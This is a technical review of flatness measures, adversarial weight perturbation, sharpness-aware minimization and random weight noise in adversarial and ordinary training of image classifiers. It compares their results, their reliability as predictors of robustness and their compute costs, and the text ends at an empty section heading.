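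For average-case flatness, Stutz and colleagues set the perturbation size $\gamma$ to 0.5 and averaged over ten random perturbations. For worst-case flatness, they set $\gamma$ to 0.00075, which is 667 times smaller, and kept the worst result of ten searches. Each search changed the weights and the images together for 20 steps on a batch of 128 images. The paper's supplement gives the worst-case $\gamma$ as 0.003 instead, so the value is uncertain.

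In one study, more than 70 versions of a ResNet-18 were trained on CIFAR-10 with different losses, optimizers, batch sizes, activation functions and regularizers. Most used PGD-7 and ran for 150 epochs. Robust loss had a correlation of 0.85 with average-case flatness but only 0.54 with worst-case flatness. Squaring these correlations shows that a straight-line fit accounts for 72% of the variation in robust loss with average-case flatness and 29% with worst-case flatness. Using attacked images to measure flatness matters, because average-case flatness measured on clean images had a correlation of only 0.27 with robust loss.

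The table shows some of the results. Robust accuracy is measured with AutoAttack on 1,000 test images, so differences of one or two percentage points mean little. The flatness values are for the last checkpoint.

| Training method | Robust, best | Robust, last | Average-case flatness | Worst-case flatness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra unlabeled data | 51.1% | 51.1% | 0.32 | 1.20 |
| AutoAugment | 46.5% | 46.0% | 0.49 | 0.69 |
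| AWP | 46.4% | 45.7% | 0.35 | 2.68 |
| Label noise | 44.5% | 43.8% | 0.33 | 0.93 |
| Weight clipping | 43.5% | 43.5% | 0.41 | 4.57 |
| TRADES | 46.6% | 43.3% | 0.57 | 2.25 |
| Entropy-SGD | 43.1% | 41.4% | 0.28 | 1.80 |
| Plain adversarial training | 45.4% | 37.2% | 1.21 | 6.48 |

AutoAugment strongly distorts the training images, and label noise gives some images random labels. Weight clipping caps the size of every weight. Entropy-SGD takes noisy gradient steps around the current weights to find broad regions of low loss.

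Every method in the table gave a flatter loss landscape than plain training on both measures and was more robust at the last checkpoint. But label noise, weight clipping and Entropy-SGD had lower accuracy than plain training when each was measured at its best checkpoint. Their flatness seems to be associated more with avoiding the late decline in accuracy than with reaching a higher peak.

### How flat AWP makes a network

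AWP lowered average-case flatness by 71% and worst-case flatness by 59% compared with plain training. Its effect on average-case flatness was at least as large, even though it trains against a worst-case perturbation.

A comparison of larger networks gives the opposite result. Stutz and colleagues also measured eight networks from RobustBench, a public collection of robust classifiers. One was a TRADES network. Another, from Wu and colleagues, is almost certainly their TRADES network with AWP, because it has the same clean accuracy of 85.36%. The network with AWP had an average-case flatness of 0.49, compared with 0.61 for TRADES alone, and a worst-case flatness of 0.09, compared with 0.43. Different groups trained the two networks, so AWP may not account for the whole difference, but the comparison shows that AWP can accompany a large improvement in worst-case flatness.

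On the ResNet-18, however, AWP left the network very sensitive to the worst perturbations. The worst perturbation found by the search raised the robust loss by 2.68, from 1.31 to about 4. A network that gave all ten classes equal probability would have a loss of 2.3. AWP's network also looked particularly sharp along adversarial directions in the plots. The plots covered perturbations of up to 2.5% of the weights' norm, whereas AWP had trained with a limit of 1%.

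The difference between the two searches probably explains much of this. AWP takes a single ascent step on images it has already attacked. The search that measures worst-case flatness takes 20 steps, adjusts the images along the way and restarts ten times, so it can find directions that AWP never trained against, much as longer searches did in the ordinary networks that Andriushchenko and Flammarion studied.

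On this network, AutoAugment and label noise both had much better worst-case flatness than AWP, even though neither perturbs the weights. The AutoAugment model may be flat largely because it never fit its training data closely. At the end of training, it correctly classified only 52% of attacked training images, compared with 89% for plain training.

AWP can also improve robustness without lowering either flatness measure. With weight perturbations limited to $\gamma = 0.001$ during training, the last checkpoint reached 41.3% accuracy under AutoAttack, about four points above plain training. Its average-case flatness (1.44) and worst-case flatness (13.82) were both higher than for plain training. The best checkpoints of the two runs had equal accuracy, so this weak form of AWP reduced only the decline in accuracy late in training.

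### How reliable the worst-case measure is

Stutz and colleagues caution that worst-case flatness depends more on the chosen perturbation size than average-case flatness does, which makes it harder to compare methods. Average-case flatness was clearly related to robust loss at every size they tried, from 0.25 to 1. Worst-case flatness had a fairly clear relationship with robust loss at 0.00075, apart from a few outliers that included AWP, but the relationship weakened at 0.003 and 0.005.

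Worst-case flatness also varies between training runs. The plain network's value fell from 6.49 to 5.1 when it was retrained, a larger change than the difference between AWP and Entropy-SGD in the table. Random variation in a measure lowers its correlation with other measures, so the true correlation between worst-case flatness and robust loss may be stronger than 0.54.

Within a single training run, the random and worst-case measures both rose as robust overfitting set in, and so did the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian. The eigenvalue was of little use for comparing different networks, however. Doubling the weights of the convolutional layers lowered it from 1,990 to 505 without changing the network's robustness.

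For weight clipping, the worst-case measure tracked robust accuracy better than the average-case measure did. Tightening the cap on each weight from 0.01 to 0.005 raised robust accuracy from 40.4% to 43.5%. Worst-case flatness improved from 7.41 to 4.58, but average-case flatness got worse, from 0.26 to 0.41. Stutz and colleagues concluded that a method needs at least some flatness, either worst-case or average-case, to succeed, which is a weaker claim than one might infer from the correlation of 0.85.

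### Why a good predictor can be a poor target

A correlation across networks doesn't show that improving average-case flatness will make a network more robust. Confidence could affect both flatness and robust loss. Suppose a network badly misclassifies an attacked image, so that its loss is roughly the wrong class's score minus the correct class's score. Doubling every score roughly doubles both the loss and the change in loss from a weight perturbation. Robust loss and flatness both get worse, but the network still classifies the same images correctly.

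In Stutz and colleagues' experiments, label smoothing, which trains the network to be less confident, lowered the robust loss from 3.91 to 2.12 and average-case flatness from 1.21 to 0.65, but raised accuracy under AutoAttack only from 37.2% to 38.8%. They note that lowering the robust loss has little effect on accuracy while the loss is above 2.3, and many networks in their comparison were above that level.

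The correlation also depends on which networks are compared. The eight RobustBench networks were, as a group, more robust and generally flatter than the ones Stutz and colleagues trained, which they took as support for their findings. Within the group, however, the sharper networks had lower robust loss. The published figures for the eight networks give a correlation of about −0.84 between robust loss and average-case flatness, or −0.78 without the most extreme network. Eight networks with different designs and training data are too few to establish a general rule, but they show that a trend across groups can easily fail to hold within one of them.

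Deliberately changing flatness is a better test than measuring a correlation. Wu and colleagues' large random noise flattened the loss, but it also kept the network from fitting its training images. A correlation wouldn't reveal such side effects or show which perturbation lowers average-case flatness most efficiently. Random directions may therefore be better for measuring flatness even if gradient ascent is the better way to produce it.

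Opazo (2026), in *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function*, shows that an upper bound on the curvature of the loss in the last layer is a poor training target. The bound includes the squared norm of that layer's weights. Adding the same vector to the weights for every class changes all the class scores equally, so the network's predictions stay exactly the same, but the bound can become arbitrarily large. Training to lower the bound can then change the predictions of two networks that started with identical predictions in different ways, which Opazo observed in 45 paired tests of a single training step. Subtracting the average class weight vector from each class's weights fixes the problem.

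The relative limit in Stutz and colleagues' measures doesn't remove this ambiguity either, because the shift increases the norm of the last layer, which permits a larger perturbation. The ambiguity probably matters little for their comparison, because the usual classification loss has no slope along such shifts, so training doesn't make them grow.

The link between flatness and resistance to altered inputs is also limited in theory. Walter, Adilova and colleagues (2026) concluded in *When Flatness Does (Not) Guarantee Adversarial Robustness* that flatness implies robustness only close to an input. They found that adversarial examples farther away often lie in large, flat regions where the network is confidently wrong.

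Opazo found an error in the local guarantee, in the formula that Walter and colleagues used to calculate how far an input can move safely. The formula includes the curvature of the loss but omits its slope because it assumes that training has reached a minimum. At a minimum, though, the slope is zero only on average over the training examples. Suppose three examples have the same input, two with label 1 and one with label 0. The best network gives label 1 a probability of 2/3, and the slopes for the three examples cancel, though none is zero. Here, a small change to the input raised the loss for label 1 by more than 210 times the formula's limit.

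The slope term missing from the formula also matters in trained networks. Opazo changed the features entering the last layer of five CIFAR-10 networks by 0.1% of their norm, in the direction that raised the loss fastest. The slope term was typically 10.6 times as large as the formula's curvature term.

### Larger tests

Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Fantastic Robustness Measures*, tested flatness and other measures on 1,344 networks trained on CIFAR-10. They varied the architecture, training method, number of attack steps, batch size, data, and use of AWP and early stopping. They measured flatness on training images, whereas the main results of Stutz and colleagues use test images.

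The study compared rankings using Kendall's rank correlation, which is the share of network pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The correlation between average-case flatness and robust accuracy on test images under PGD-10 was −0.42, which means the flatter network was more accurate in about 71% of pairs if there are no ties. For worst-case flatness on attacked images, the correlation was −0.22, or about 61% of pairs. Kendall correlations are usually closer to zero than ordinary correlations. For normally distributed data, these two would correspond to ordinary correlations of about −0.61 and −0.34. Average-case flatness was again more closely related to robust accuracy than worst-case flatness, but the relationship was weaker than in the earlier study.

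Kim and colleagues compared pairs of networks whose training differed only in the use of adversarial weight perturbation (AWP). A pair scored −1 if the flatter network had higher robust accuracy and +1 if the sharper one did. The mean score was −0.64 for average-case flatness and −0.22 for worst-case flatness, so when AWP changed robust accuracy, average-case flatness changed in the same direction much more consistently than worst-case flatness did. Some of this difference may come from random variation in the worst-case measure.

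Neither measure predicted the robust generalization gap in the expected way. The correlation between the gap and average-case flatness was −0.36, so sharper networks tended to have smaller gaps. This result is partly misleading because the collection included networks with no robustness on either training or test images, which have a gap of zero. When Kim and colleagues kept only networks with a low robust loss on the training images, the correlation weakened to −0.15 for average-case flatness and −0.02 for worst-case flatness. Flatness therefore had little connection with the gap among these networks.

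Kim and colleagues also describe how such comparisons can be affected by Simpson's paradox, in which a trend within separate groups disappears or reverses when the groups are combined. Training choices such as extra data have large effects on the gap, so the correlation for any measure varied greatly between setups. The norm of the loss gradient with respect to the input predicted the gap more consistently than any flatness measure. They concluded that flatness may be an unreliable indicator even where methods that seek it improve robustness.

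*Understanding Adversarially Robust Generalization via Weight-Curvature Index* (2024) likewise describes a reliable measure of robust generalization as hard to find. More recent work on ordinary training raises two further problems:

- Flatness on training images may not carry over to test images. Jacobson and colleagues tracked average-case flatness on both during training. Late in training, the loss on test images often became sharper while the loss on training images became flatter.
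- The most informative direction may be neither random nor the worst one at a single point. *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness* (2026) compares measures on a grid of 1,152 models, all trained to the same low loss. A measure that adds up sharpness over a series of training steps had a stronger correlation with the generalization gap than worst-case measures taken at one point.

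Both results come from networks trained on clean images, so they only suggest what might happen in adversarial training.

### A direction that the training loss barely registers

Worst-case flatness also depends on which loss is used to search for the worst perturbation. In Pan's study of catastrophic overfitting, moving the weights along one direction changed the training loss by at most 7.5%, but the network lost 69–77% of its accuracy under PGD-10.

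Pan trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with FGSM and saved the current weights and their running average every 100 batches around the collapse. For each of 12 such pairs, Pan repeated the single-step attack at points along the line between the two sets of weights. The training loss stayed nearly level along all 12 lines. Along the six that ended after the collapse, most of the fall in robustness began 60–80% of the way along.

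The training loss did not show the change because the single-step attack had stopped working. Before the collapse, this attack perturbed the images in a direction similar to that of a PGD attack, with a cosine of 0.82. Within 100 batches, the cosine fell to zero. Over the same interval, clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%, while accuracy under PGD-10 fell from 44% to 11%.

A search that climbs this training loss, as AWP does, could therefore easily miss the harmful direction. Random noise of the same length would do little better, since it is spread over millions of directions. The perturbation that AWP finds would be the worst only for an attack that the network has already learned to evade.

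Pan recalculated the batch-normalization statistics before every evaluation, because the averaged weights perform at chance level with outdated statistics. The finding concerns single-step attacks. Standard adversarial training computes its loss with a multi-step attack such as PGD-10. A weight change that made the network fail against PGD-10 would normally raise that loss, and AWP could then find it through the gradient. AWP might still miss weight changes that make the network fail only against attacks stronger than the one used in training, but Pan's experiment did not test this.

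## Comparisons from ordinary training and from weight errors

Few experiments compare random noise with AWP in adversarial training, but many more compare random and adversarial weight perturbations in ordinary training. SAM is AWP without the attack on the images, and researchers have compared it with random weight perturbation on larger datasets, with more tuning, and with forms of noise that Wu and colleagues didn't try. These comparisons measure accuracy on clean test images, so they are indirect evidence about robustness. They are most useful for judging how well noise can do when researchers work hard to improve it.

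### Noise at its best size

Li and colleagues perturbed the weights of a ResNet-18 that had finished ordinary training on CIFAR-10. Random noise needed roughly 100 times the norm of an ascent step to raise the loss by the same amount.

They then tuned each method separately, trying seven perturbation lengths for SAM and four noise levels. They added Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma\lVert w_j\rVert$ to every weight in filter $w_j$, raising $\sigma$ gradually during training. The best final $\sigma$ was 0.01 on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

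That level is small for a single weight, but the noise is added to every weight, so a filter with $N$ weights receives noise of length about $\sigma\sqrt{N}\,\lVert w_j\rVert$. Most filters in a ResNet-18 have between 576 and 4,608 weights, which puts the relative size γ between about 0.24 and 0.68, depending on the layer. In Wu and colleagues' adversarial training, noise had almost no effect up to γ = 0.3 and did harm from γ = 0.6. The best noise for ordinary training falls largely between those two values, a range they didn't discuss.

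SAM worked best on CIFAR-100 with a perturbation of length 0.2. *Efficient Generalization Improvement Guided by Random Weight Perturbation* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2022), an earlier version of this work, reports that the weights of an untrained ResNet-18 have a norm of about 80. Dividing 0.2 by that norm gives a γ of about 0.0025, which is within the range where AWP works well.

### Two repairs for random noise

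Noise this large makes it hard for the network to settle, as the convergence bound predicts. Li and colleagues' main repair mixes the noisy gradient with one from the unperturbed weights. Each training step goes as follows:

1. Draw two batches of images, $B_1$ and $B_2$, and one noise vector $v$.
2. Compute the gradient on $B_1$ at the noisy weights $w+v$.
3. Compute the gradient on $B_2$ at the unperturbed weights $w$.
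4. Combine the two gradients and apply the result to $w$.

With learning rate $\eta$ and mixing weight $\lambda$, the update is

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\big[\lambda\,\nabla L_{B_1}(w+v) + (1-\lambda)\,\nabla L_{B_2}(w)\big].$$

The noisy gradient pushes the weights toward a broad region of low loss, and the gradient at $w$ keeps the local information that large noise blurs. Li and colleagues used $\lambda = 0.5$, which divides the noise terms in the convergence bound by four. They could then raise $\sigma$ to 0.015 on the CIFAR datasets, which corresponds to a γ between about 0.36 and 1.02.

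The other repair scales the noise by past gradients. For filter $j$ at step $t$, the variance of the noise on each weight becomes

$$\frac{\sigma^2\lVert w_j\rVert^2}{\sqrt{1+c\sum_{i=1}^{t-1}b^{\,t-i-1}\lVert g_{i,j}\rVert^2}},$$

where $g_{i,j}$ is the filter's gradient at step $i$. The constant $c = 0.1$ sets the strength of the adjustment, and $b = 0.99$ makes old gradients count for less. If a filter's gradient norm stays at 1, the sum approaches 100 and the standard deviation of its noise falls by a factor of about 1.8. If the norm stays at 0.1, the noise barely changes. The gradients come from earlier updates, so this adjustment needs no extra pass through the network.

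SAM's ascent step moves filters with large gradients the most, whereas the scaled noise moves them the least. The signs of the noise are also still random, so any benefit from the scaling comes from distributing the noise better across filters and isn't evidence that it helps to move weights in the direction that increases the loss.

### Results on CIFAR and ImageNet

The table gives clean test accuracy from Li and colleagues' experiments. "Scaled" noise uses past gradients, and "mixed" noise adds the gradient at the unperturbed weights.

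| Network and dataset | Plain training | SAM | Plain noise | Scaled noise | Mixed noise | Both repairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 96.10% | 96.56% | 96.01% | 96.30% | 96.58% | 96.68% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 78.10% | 80.48% | 80.21% | 80.71% | 81.18% | 81.38% |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-10 | 96.85% | 97.35% | 96.73% | 96.89% | 97.21% | 97.27% |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-100 | 82.51% | 84.68% | 83.67% | 83.96% | 84.37% | 84.62% |
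| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 76.62% | 77.15% | 76.77% | 77.02% | 77.82% | 78.04% |

Plain noise achieves nearly nine tenths of SAM's gain for the ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, but less than a third for the ResNet-50 on ImageNet and none on CIFAR-10. Even when the noise is increased gradually and scaled by filter, it never beats SAM in the table.

Mixing changes the ranking on ImageNet, where mixed noise beats SAM by 0.67 points and noise with both repairs beats it by 0.89. SAM stays ahead on the WideResNet, but its lead over noise with both repairs is less than 0.1 points on each dataset, which is within the variation between runs.

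Part of mixed noise's advantage may come from extra data. Each step uses two batches of 256 images, whereas SAM processes one batch twice. Averaging gradients from two batches also makes the update less noisy. This could matter on ImageNet, where Li and colleagues note that training usually ends before networks have learned all they can. Their tables don't include plain training with two batches per step, which would show how much the extra images contribute.

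On CIFAR-100, the ResNet-18 with both repairs reached 81.14% when both gradients used the same batch and 81.38% when they used different batches. The same-batch result is still 0.66 points above SAM, so the extra images in a second batch can't explain most of the advantage on that dataset.

The method with the flatter plot was again not the better one. Li and colleagues plotted a flatter loss landscape for plain noise than for SAM, but plain noise gave lower accuracy and a much larger top Hessian eigenvalue. They suggest that large noise smoothed the loss too much and kept the weights from converging well.

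### Swapping the batch

SAM normally computes its ascent direction and its update on the same batch. Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 with the ascent direction taken from a different batch, and accuracy fell from 80.48% to 78.30%. Plain training reached 78.10%, so the change removed about nine tenths of SAM's gain.

The swapped direction is still a gradient of the training loss. If SAM worked by moving the weights in a direction that raises the loss on the whole training set, another batch should give a usable estimate of that direction. Most of the benefit must therefore come from something specific to the images in the current batch.

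A first-order expansion shows what the swap removes. Let $g_B$ be the gradient on the update batch and $g_{B'}$ the gradient on another batch. For an ascent step of length $r$ along $g_{B'}$,

$$L_B\!\left(w+r\,\frac{g_{B'}}{\lVert g_{B'}\rVert}\right)\approx L_B(w)+r\,\lVert g_B\rVert\cos\theta,$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the two gradients. When the batches are the same, the cosine is 1 and the loss rises by the full $r\lVert g_B\rVert$.

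Each batch gradient has a part shared by all batches and a part specific to its images. Suppose, for illustration, that the shared part has squared norm 1 and the image-specific part has squared norm 9. If the image-specific parts of two batches are perpendicular, the cosine between the two gradients is only 0.1, so swapping batches removes nine tenths of the rise in loss. Late in ordinary training, the shared part does become small because the network fits nearly every image.

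With the same batch, SAM thus discourages weights at which individual batches have steep slopes, even when those slopes cancel across the training set. With different batches, it mostly penalizes the slope they share. *Unveiling m-Sharpness Through the Structure of Stochastic Gradient Noise* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion using a theoretical model of SAM in which the structure of the random variation between batch gradients is crucial to regularization.

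The repaired noise isn't tied to particular images in this way, which explains why changing its second batch had so little effect. It can match SAM without the information SAM depends on, so the two methods probably improve generalization in different ways. The work on AWP has no test like this swap. Its result fits Yu and colleagues' finding that AWP's performance depends strongly on which images are used to compute its direction.

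### Full-batch and small-batch ascent

The same issue affects the comparison by Andriushchenko and Flammarion, who trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-34 on CIFAR-100. Only SAM with a separate perturbation for each batch of 128 images improved accuracy substantially. Random perturbation helped only marginally, and "full-batch" SAM did not help substantially either. The researchers concluded that both a worst-case direction and a small batch are essential.

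Andriushchenko and Flammarion's "full-batch SAM" took the ascent step on one batch and the update on another, rather than computing a gradient over the whole training set. This is in effect the same swap that Li and colleagues tested, so the two results agree closely, but neither experiment directly tested an exact full-batch direction on a deep network. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tuned the perturbation length for their SAM experiments, trying six values from 0.025 to 0.4, so a poor choice of length is unlikely to explain the failure.

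They tested the exact full-batch direction on a much smaller problem, a regression with 20 training examples and 30 input variables. Full-batch SAM barely improved on ordinary training, even at its best perturbation length, while SAM with a separate perturbation for each example did far better. Their approximate calculation for this type of model suggests that the per-example version's effect is about $n$ times as strong, where $n$ is the number of training examples.

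In deep networks, SAM's gain also depended on how many images shared a perturbation. With the update batch fixed at 256 images, the gain grew steadily as fewer images shared one. With 1,024 images per perturbation, SAM reached 93.20% accuracy on CIFAR-10, below the 93.83% that plain training achieved with batches of 128.

A more exact search for the worst case didn't help. Training with ten ascent steps instead of one halved the best perturbation length on CIFAR-10, from 0.1 to 0.05, with no noticeable gain in accuracy. Wu and colleagues found the same with AWP. "Worst-case" is therefore a loose description, since these methods need only a single step that increases the loss on the images in the update.

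The random arm of this comparison is weaker evidence because the experimental details don't include the size of the random perturbation. If the size was similar to SAM's, the noise was far too small to have much effect, and the result shows only that direction matters when perturbations are the same size.

### Equal length and best length

Han, Kleesiek and Kamp (2026), in *Probing SAM Perturbations Through Statistical Replay*, ran a cleaner version of this test. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with SAM, then replaced the ascent direction with a random one of the same length, 0.09. In separate runs they trained with much larger Gaussian noise, after trying 60 settings. The table gives averages over three runs and the last 50 of 250 epochs. The networks trained without data augmentation, so the accuracies are low for this dataset.

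| Weight perturbation | Weight decay | Training accuracy | Validation accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | 99.03% | 76.69% |
| Random direction, SAM's length | Yes | 99.03% | 76.48% |
| SAM | Yes | 100.00% | 80.47% |
| None | No | 99.96% | 78.08% |
| Gaussian noise, 0.0625 per weight | No | 98.48% | 79.52% |
| Gaussian noise, 0.075 per weight | No | 95.67% | 80.11% |
| Gaussian noise, 0.0875 per weight | No | 89.85% | 79.61% |

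When random noise and SAM's perturbation have the same length, SAM's entire gain comes from its direction. When the noise is tuned to its best size, its validation accuracy comes within 0.4 points of SAM's. The two results differ because the best noise is much longer than SAM's perturbation. Its standard deviation of 0.075 across about 11 million weights gives a length of about 250, nearly 2,800 times SAM's.

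The runs don't match exactly, since SAM used weight decay and the large noise did not. Without weight decay, the weights can grow until the same noise is smaller relative to them. Noise also had the advantage of a much wider search, but it still left training accuracy 4.3 points lower than SAM did. Slightly more noise lowered it by almost another six points.

Han and colleagues also tried to transfer SAM's perturbations to a different run. They recorded the average and spread of SAM's perturbation for each weight over groups of ten batches, then drew new perturbations with the same statistics during plain training. Validation accuracy reached only 78.4–78.6%, compared with 78.1% without perturbation. This fits the batch-swap result, because the average and spread don't preserve the match between each perturbation and the images it was computed from.

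### Training for errors in the weights

Noise has a clearer advantage when the trained network must tolerate large random errors in its weights. Jacobson and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 and, at test time, added Gaussian errors scaled to the largest weights in each filter. They tuned SAM and noise separately, first with a constant perturbation size and then with one that increased quadratically from zero.

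| Error level at test time | SAM, constant | Noise, constant | SAM, rising | Noise, rising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 79.12% | 77.65% | 79.49% | 78.26% |
| 0.05 | 66.51% | 71.04% | 68.11% | 72.43% |
| 0.07 | 53.61% | 61.36% | 60.24% | 65.27% |

Without weight errors at test time, SAM reached 81.15% and plain training 79.31%, while training with constant noise reached at most 78.96%. Li and colleagues gained more than two points from plain noise with the same architecture and dataset. Their noise rose gradually and was scaled differently, so the details of the noise matter.

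SAM did poorly under large weight errors because it couldn't train with large enough perturbations. Jacobson and colleagues found that strong ascent steps quickly led the network into flat regions where the gradients were too small to keep learning. With a constant perturbation length of 0.8, accuracy without weight errors fell to 72.34%. Starting with smaller perturbations let SAM use a final length of 1.0 instead of 0.3. Training with noise had less of this problem, but it also benefited from a gradual start at every error level tested.

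Simulations of two kinds of analog memory gave the same ranking. SAM was better on the type with small errors (80.28% to 78.95%), and noise was better on the type with large errors (73.96% to 68.42%).

Digital memory can also corrupt weights. Running it at low voltage saves energy but flips some of the stored bits, and an attacker may be able to flip chosen bits. In *Random and Adversarial Bit Error Robustness*, Stutz, Chandramoorthy and colleagues (2021) trained networks against both kinds of error. Random training flips each bit with a fixed probability. Adversarial training uses ten steps of gradient ascent to choose a limited number of flips that raise the loss. Both methods update the weights by combining the gradient at the corrupted weights with the gradient at the intact weights, as in Li and colleagues' mixed noise, but they compute both gradients on the same batch.

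Random training protected networks against random flips. With 1.5% of bits flipped, it raised CIFAR-10 accuracy from 87.8% to 91.4%, compared with a network that only had a cap on the size of its weights. It also gave considerable protection against deliberate flips:

| Training on CIFAR-10 | No flips | 160 chosen flips | 320 | 480 | 640 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight cap only | 94.66% | 79.52% | 39.24% | 20.88% | 16.07% |
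| Weight cap and random flips | 94.58% | 85.34% | 66.14% | 45.76% | 19.64% |
| Weight cap and adversarial flips | 94.46% | 84.80% | 73.78% | 44.94% | 22.57% |

Adversarial training had a clear advantage only at 320 flips. The difference was much larger on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, where accuracy under 240 chosen flips was 58.3% after adversarial training and 18.8% after random training.

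Random training again needed far more corruption, flipping 2% of the CIFAR-10 network's bits (about 880,000), while adversarial training flipped at most 160. The random flips also had to change from step to step. *Bit Error Robustness for Energy-Efficient DNN Accelerators* (Stutz, Chandramoorthy and colleagues, 2020), an earlier study of random flips alone, showed that training on one chip's fixed pattern of errors doesn't protect against other patterns.

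The adversarial version was hard to train. Stutz and colleagues report that the loss at the corrupted weights could be ten or a hundred times the normal loss, so they had to limit the size of each gradient entry. Small changes to the attack's step size, momentum or gradient normalization could prevent convergence or weaken the resulting protection. Allowing more bit flips during training didn't improve robustness on CIFAR-10, because the task became too difficult. AWP avoids much of this difficulty by taking a single step within a small relative limit.

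### What may fail to carry over

In ordinary training, a network can fit its training data slightly less well without losing accuracy on new data. In Han and colleagues' experiment, the best noise lowered training accuracy from almost 100% to about 96% while validation accuracy rose. Adversarial training leaves much less room for a worse fit, which is why large noise failed in Wu and colleagues' experiment.

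Mixing might help with this, because the gradient at the unperturbed weights lets the network keep fitting its data. But in adversarial training, that gradient also leads to robust overfitting. Half of every update would still push the network to memorize hard images, and the noisy half might not counteract that push. Li and colleagues' results come from ordinary training, so they can't show whether it would.

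The batch-swap result may also change in adversarial training. Because the robust loss stays high, the part of the gradient shared by all batches probably remains larger than in ordinary training. If the shared and image-specific parts had equal squared norms, the cosine between two batches' gradients would be 0.5 instead of the 0.1 in the earlier example. An ascent direction from another batch would then keep half its effect on the loss, and AWP might work even with a perturbation computed on different images.

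The noise schedule would also need retuning. Stutz and colleagues started flipping bits only once the normal CIFAR-10 loss fell below 1.75, because earlier corruption could stop the network from learning. Early in adversarial training, the loss on most attacked images stays near or above that threshold, so the same rule would delay the noise considerably. The delay could be useful, since robust overfitting also starts late.

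## What each kind of perturbation costs to compute

Random noise saves a lot of time over SAM in ordinary training, because SAM doubles the time per step and noise adds almost nothing. It saves relatively little over AWP in adversarial training with a multi-step attack, because the attack on the images already takes most of the time and AWP's extra gradient adds little. A larger saving could make noise worth using even if it trained a slightly less robust network than AWP.

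### Counting passes

A forward pass computes the loss on a batch of images, and a backward pass computes the gradients. Ordinary training does one of each per step. SAM does two of each, the first pair to find the ascent direction and the second to compute the update. Du, Yan and colleagues (2021) measured almost exactly this ratio in *Efficient Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Improved Training of Neural Networks*. On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 processed 3,387 images per second in ordinary training and 1,717 with SAM.

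Adversarial training adds one pass for every attack step. With $k$ attack steps, plain adversarial training takes $k+1$ passes. AWP adds $K$ ascent steps on the weights and can repeat the attack and the ascent $A$ times, so it takes

$$A(k+K)+1$$

passes. With PGD-10 and the default of one ascent step and no repetition, that is 12 passes instead of 11, an increase of 9%. *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* reports an increase of about 8% in training time.

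With default settings and a $k$-step attack, AWP's relative overhead is $1/(k+1)$. This is 12.5% with PGD-7 and 50% with a single-step attack, where AWP takes three passes instead of two. With no attack, the overhead is 100%, the same as SAM's. Plain random noise adds no passes, so replacing the ascent step with noise saves half the computation in ordinary training, a third in single-step adversarial training, and only a twelfth with PGD-10, where AWP's extra pass takes about as much computation as an eleventh attack step.

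The more elaborate versions of AWP take much more computation. Ten ascent steps bring the total to 21 passes, and repeating the whole procedure three times brings it to 34, more than three times as many as plain adversarial training. Wu and colleagues gained little from either. The low-loss method of Yu and colleagues benefits from extra steps, up to about seven. Seven steps would take about 18 passes, 64% more than plain training, but the actual number is probably lower because the ascent often stops sooner early in training.

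The TRADES loss covers both clean and attacked images, so the update takes about two passes, and AWP's ascent step takes about two more. AWP raises the total from about 12 passes to 14, or 17%.

Single-step training is so fast that a 50% increase in training time can add only a few minutes. *Fast is better than free* (2020) reports a CIFAR-10 run that took 12.17 minutes and reached 46.06% robust accuracy under PGD. If time scales with the number of passes, AWP would lengthen that run to about 18 minutes. The increase matters more to someone training hundreds of networks or using a much larger dataset.

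Counting all passes as equal is only roughly accurate, because an attack step needs gradients for the pixels but not for the weights. If the software skips the weight gradients, an attack step takes about two thirds as much computation as a training pass, and AWP's overhead rises to about 13% with PGD-10 and 60% with a single-step attack.

Pass counts predict training time even less reliably for methods that add penalties. *Bridging the Performance Gap between FGSM and PGD Adversarial Training* (2020) compares PGD-20 training with a single-step method that penalizes the curvature of the loss. By the paper's count, the PGD attack takes 20 passes, and the single-step attack and penalty together take three. These counts suggest that the single-step method should need less than a fifth of the time, but it needed half. Computing the gradient of a curvature penalty probably takes longer than an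 ordinary pass.

### Costs outside the count

Both kinds of perturbation need a little extra memory, because the trainer must restore the original weights before applying the update. At four bytes per weight, a copy of the weights takes about 44 megabytes for a ResNet-18 with 11 million weights and about 185 megabytes for a WideResNet with 46 million. Jin and colleagues measured 12,875 megabytes of memory use when training such a WideResNet with TRADES, so the copy would add about 1.4%. Random noise doesn't require the copy, since the computer can regenerate the noise from its random seed and subtract it.

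Drawing the noise also takes little compute. It requires one random number per weight, whereas most weights in a ResNet-18 are used in at least 2,000 multiplications during one forward pass over 128 CIFAR images.

During training, batch normalization keeps running averages of each layer's outputs, which the finished network uses at test time. If the trainer updates these averages while the weights are perturbed, they won't match the network that will classify test images. The mismatch is likely to be worse for noise than for AWP, because noise perturbations are much larger. Freezing the averages during perturbed passes adds no computation. Recalculating them takes one forward pass over the training images, which adds about 3% to PGD-10 training if the trainer does it every epoch to find the best checkpoint.

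Searching for a good perturbation size can take far more compute than the perturbations themselves. Each size requires a full training run, and a PGD-10 run with noise takes 11 passes per step. One tuning run therefore takes as much compute as the extra ascent steps in 11 AWP runs.

AWP also seems easier to tune than noise, since the same range of γ worked for its plain and TRADES versions and a trainer can start from a published value. Noise has no established range in adversarial training. Even in ordinary training, Li and colleagues used levels of plain and scaled noise that varied tenfold, from 0.001 for a vision transformer on CIFAR to 0.01 for convolutional networks. Their SAM perturbation lengths varied fourfold, from 0.05 to 0.2.

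Plotting the robust loss to check whether a perturbation has flattened it also takes time, because each point requires a new attack. Wu and colleagues took about two hours on one graphics card to plot the loss of a single ResNet-18 along a line, and about four days to plot it over a plane.

Methods that keep their noise at test time also take a lot of computation to evaluate. A 20-step attack that averages gradients over 20 draws of the weights at each step needs 400 passes instead of 20.

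### Running two passes at once

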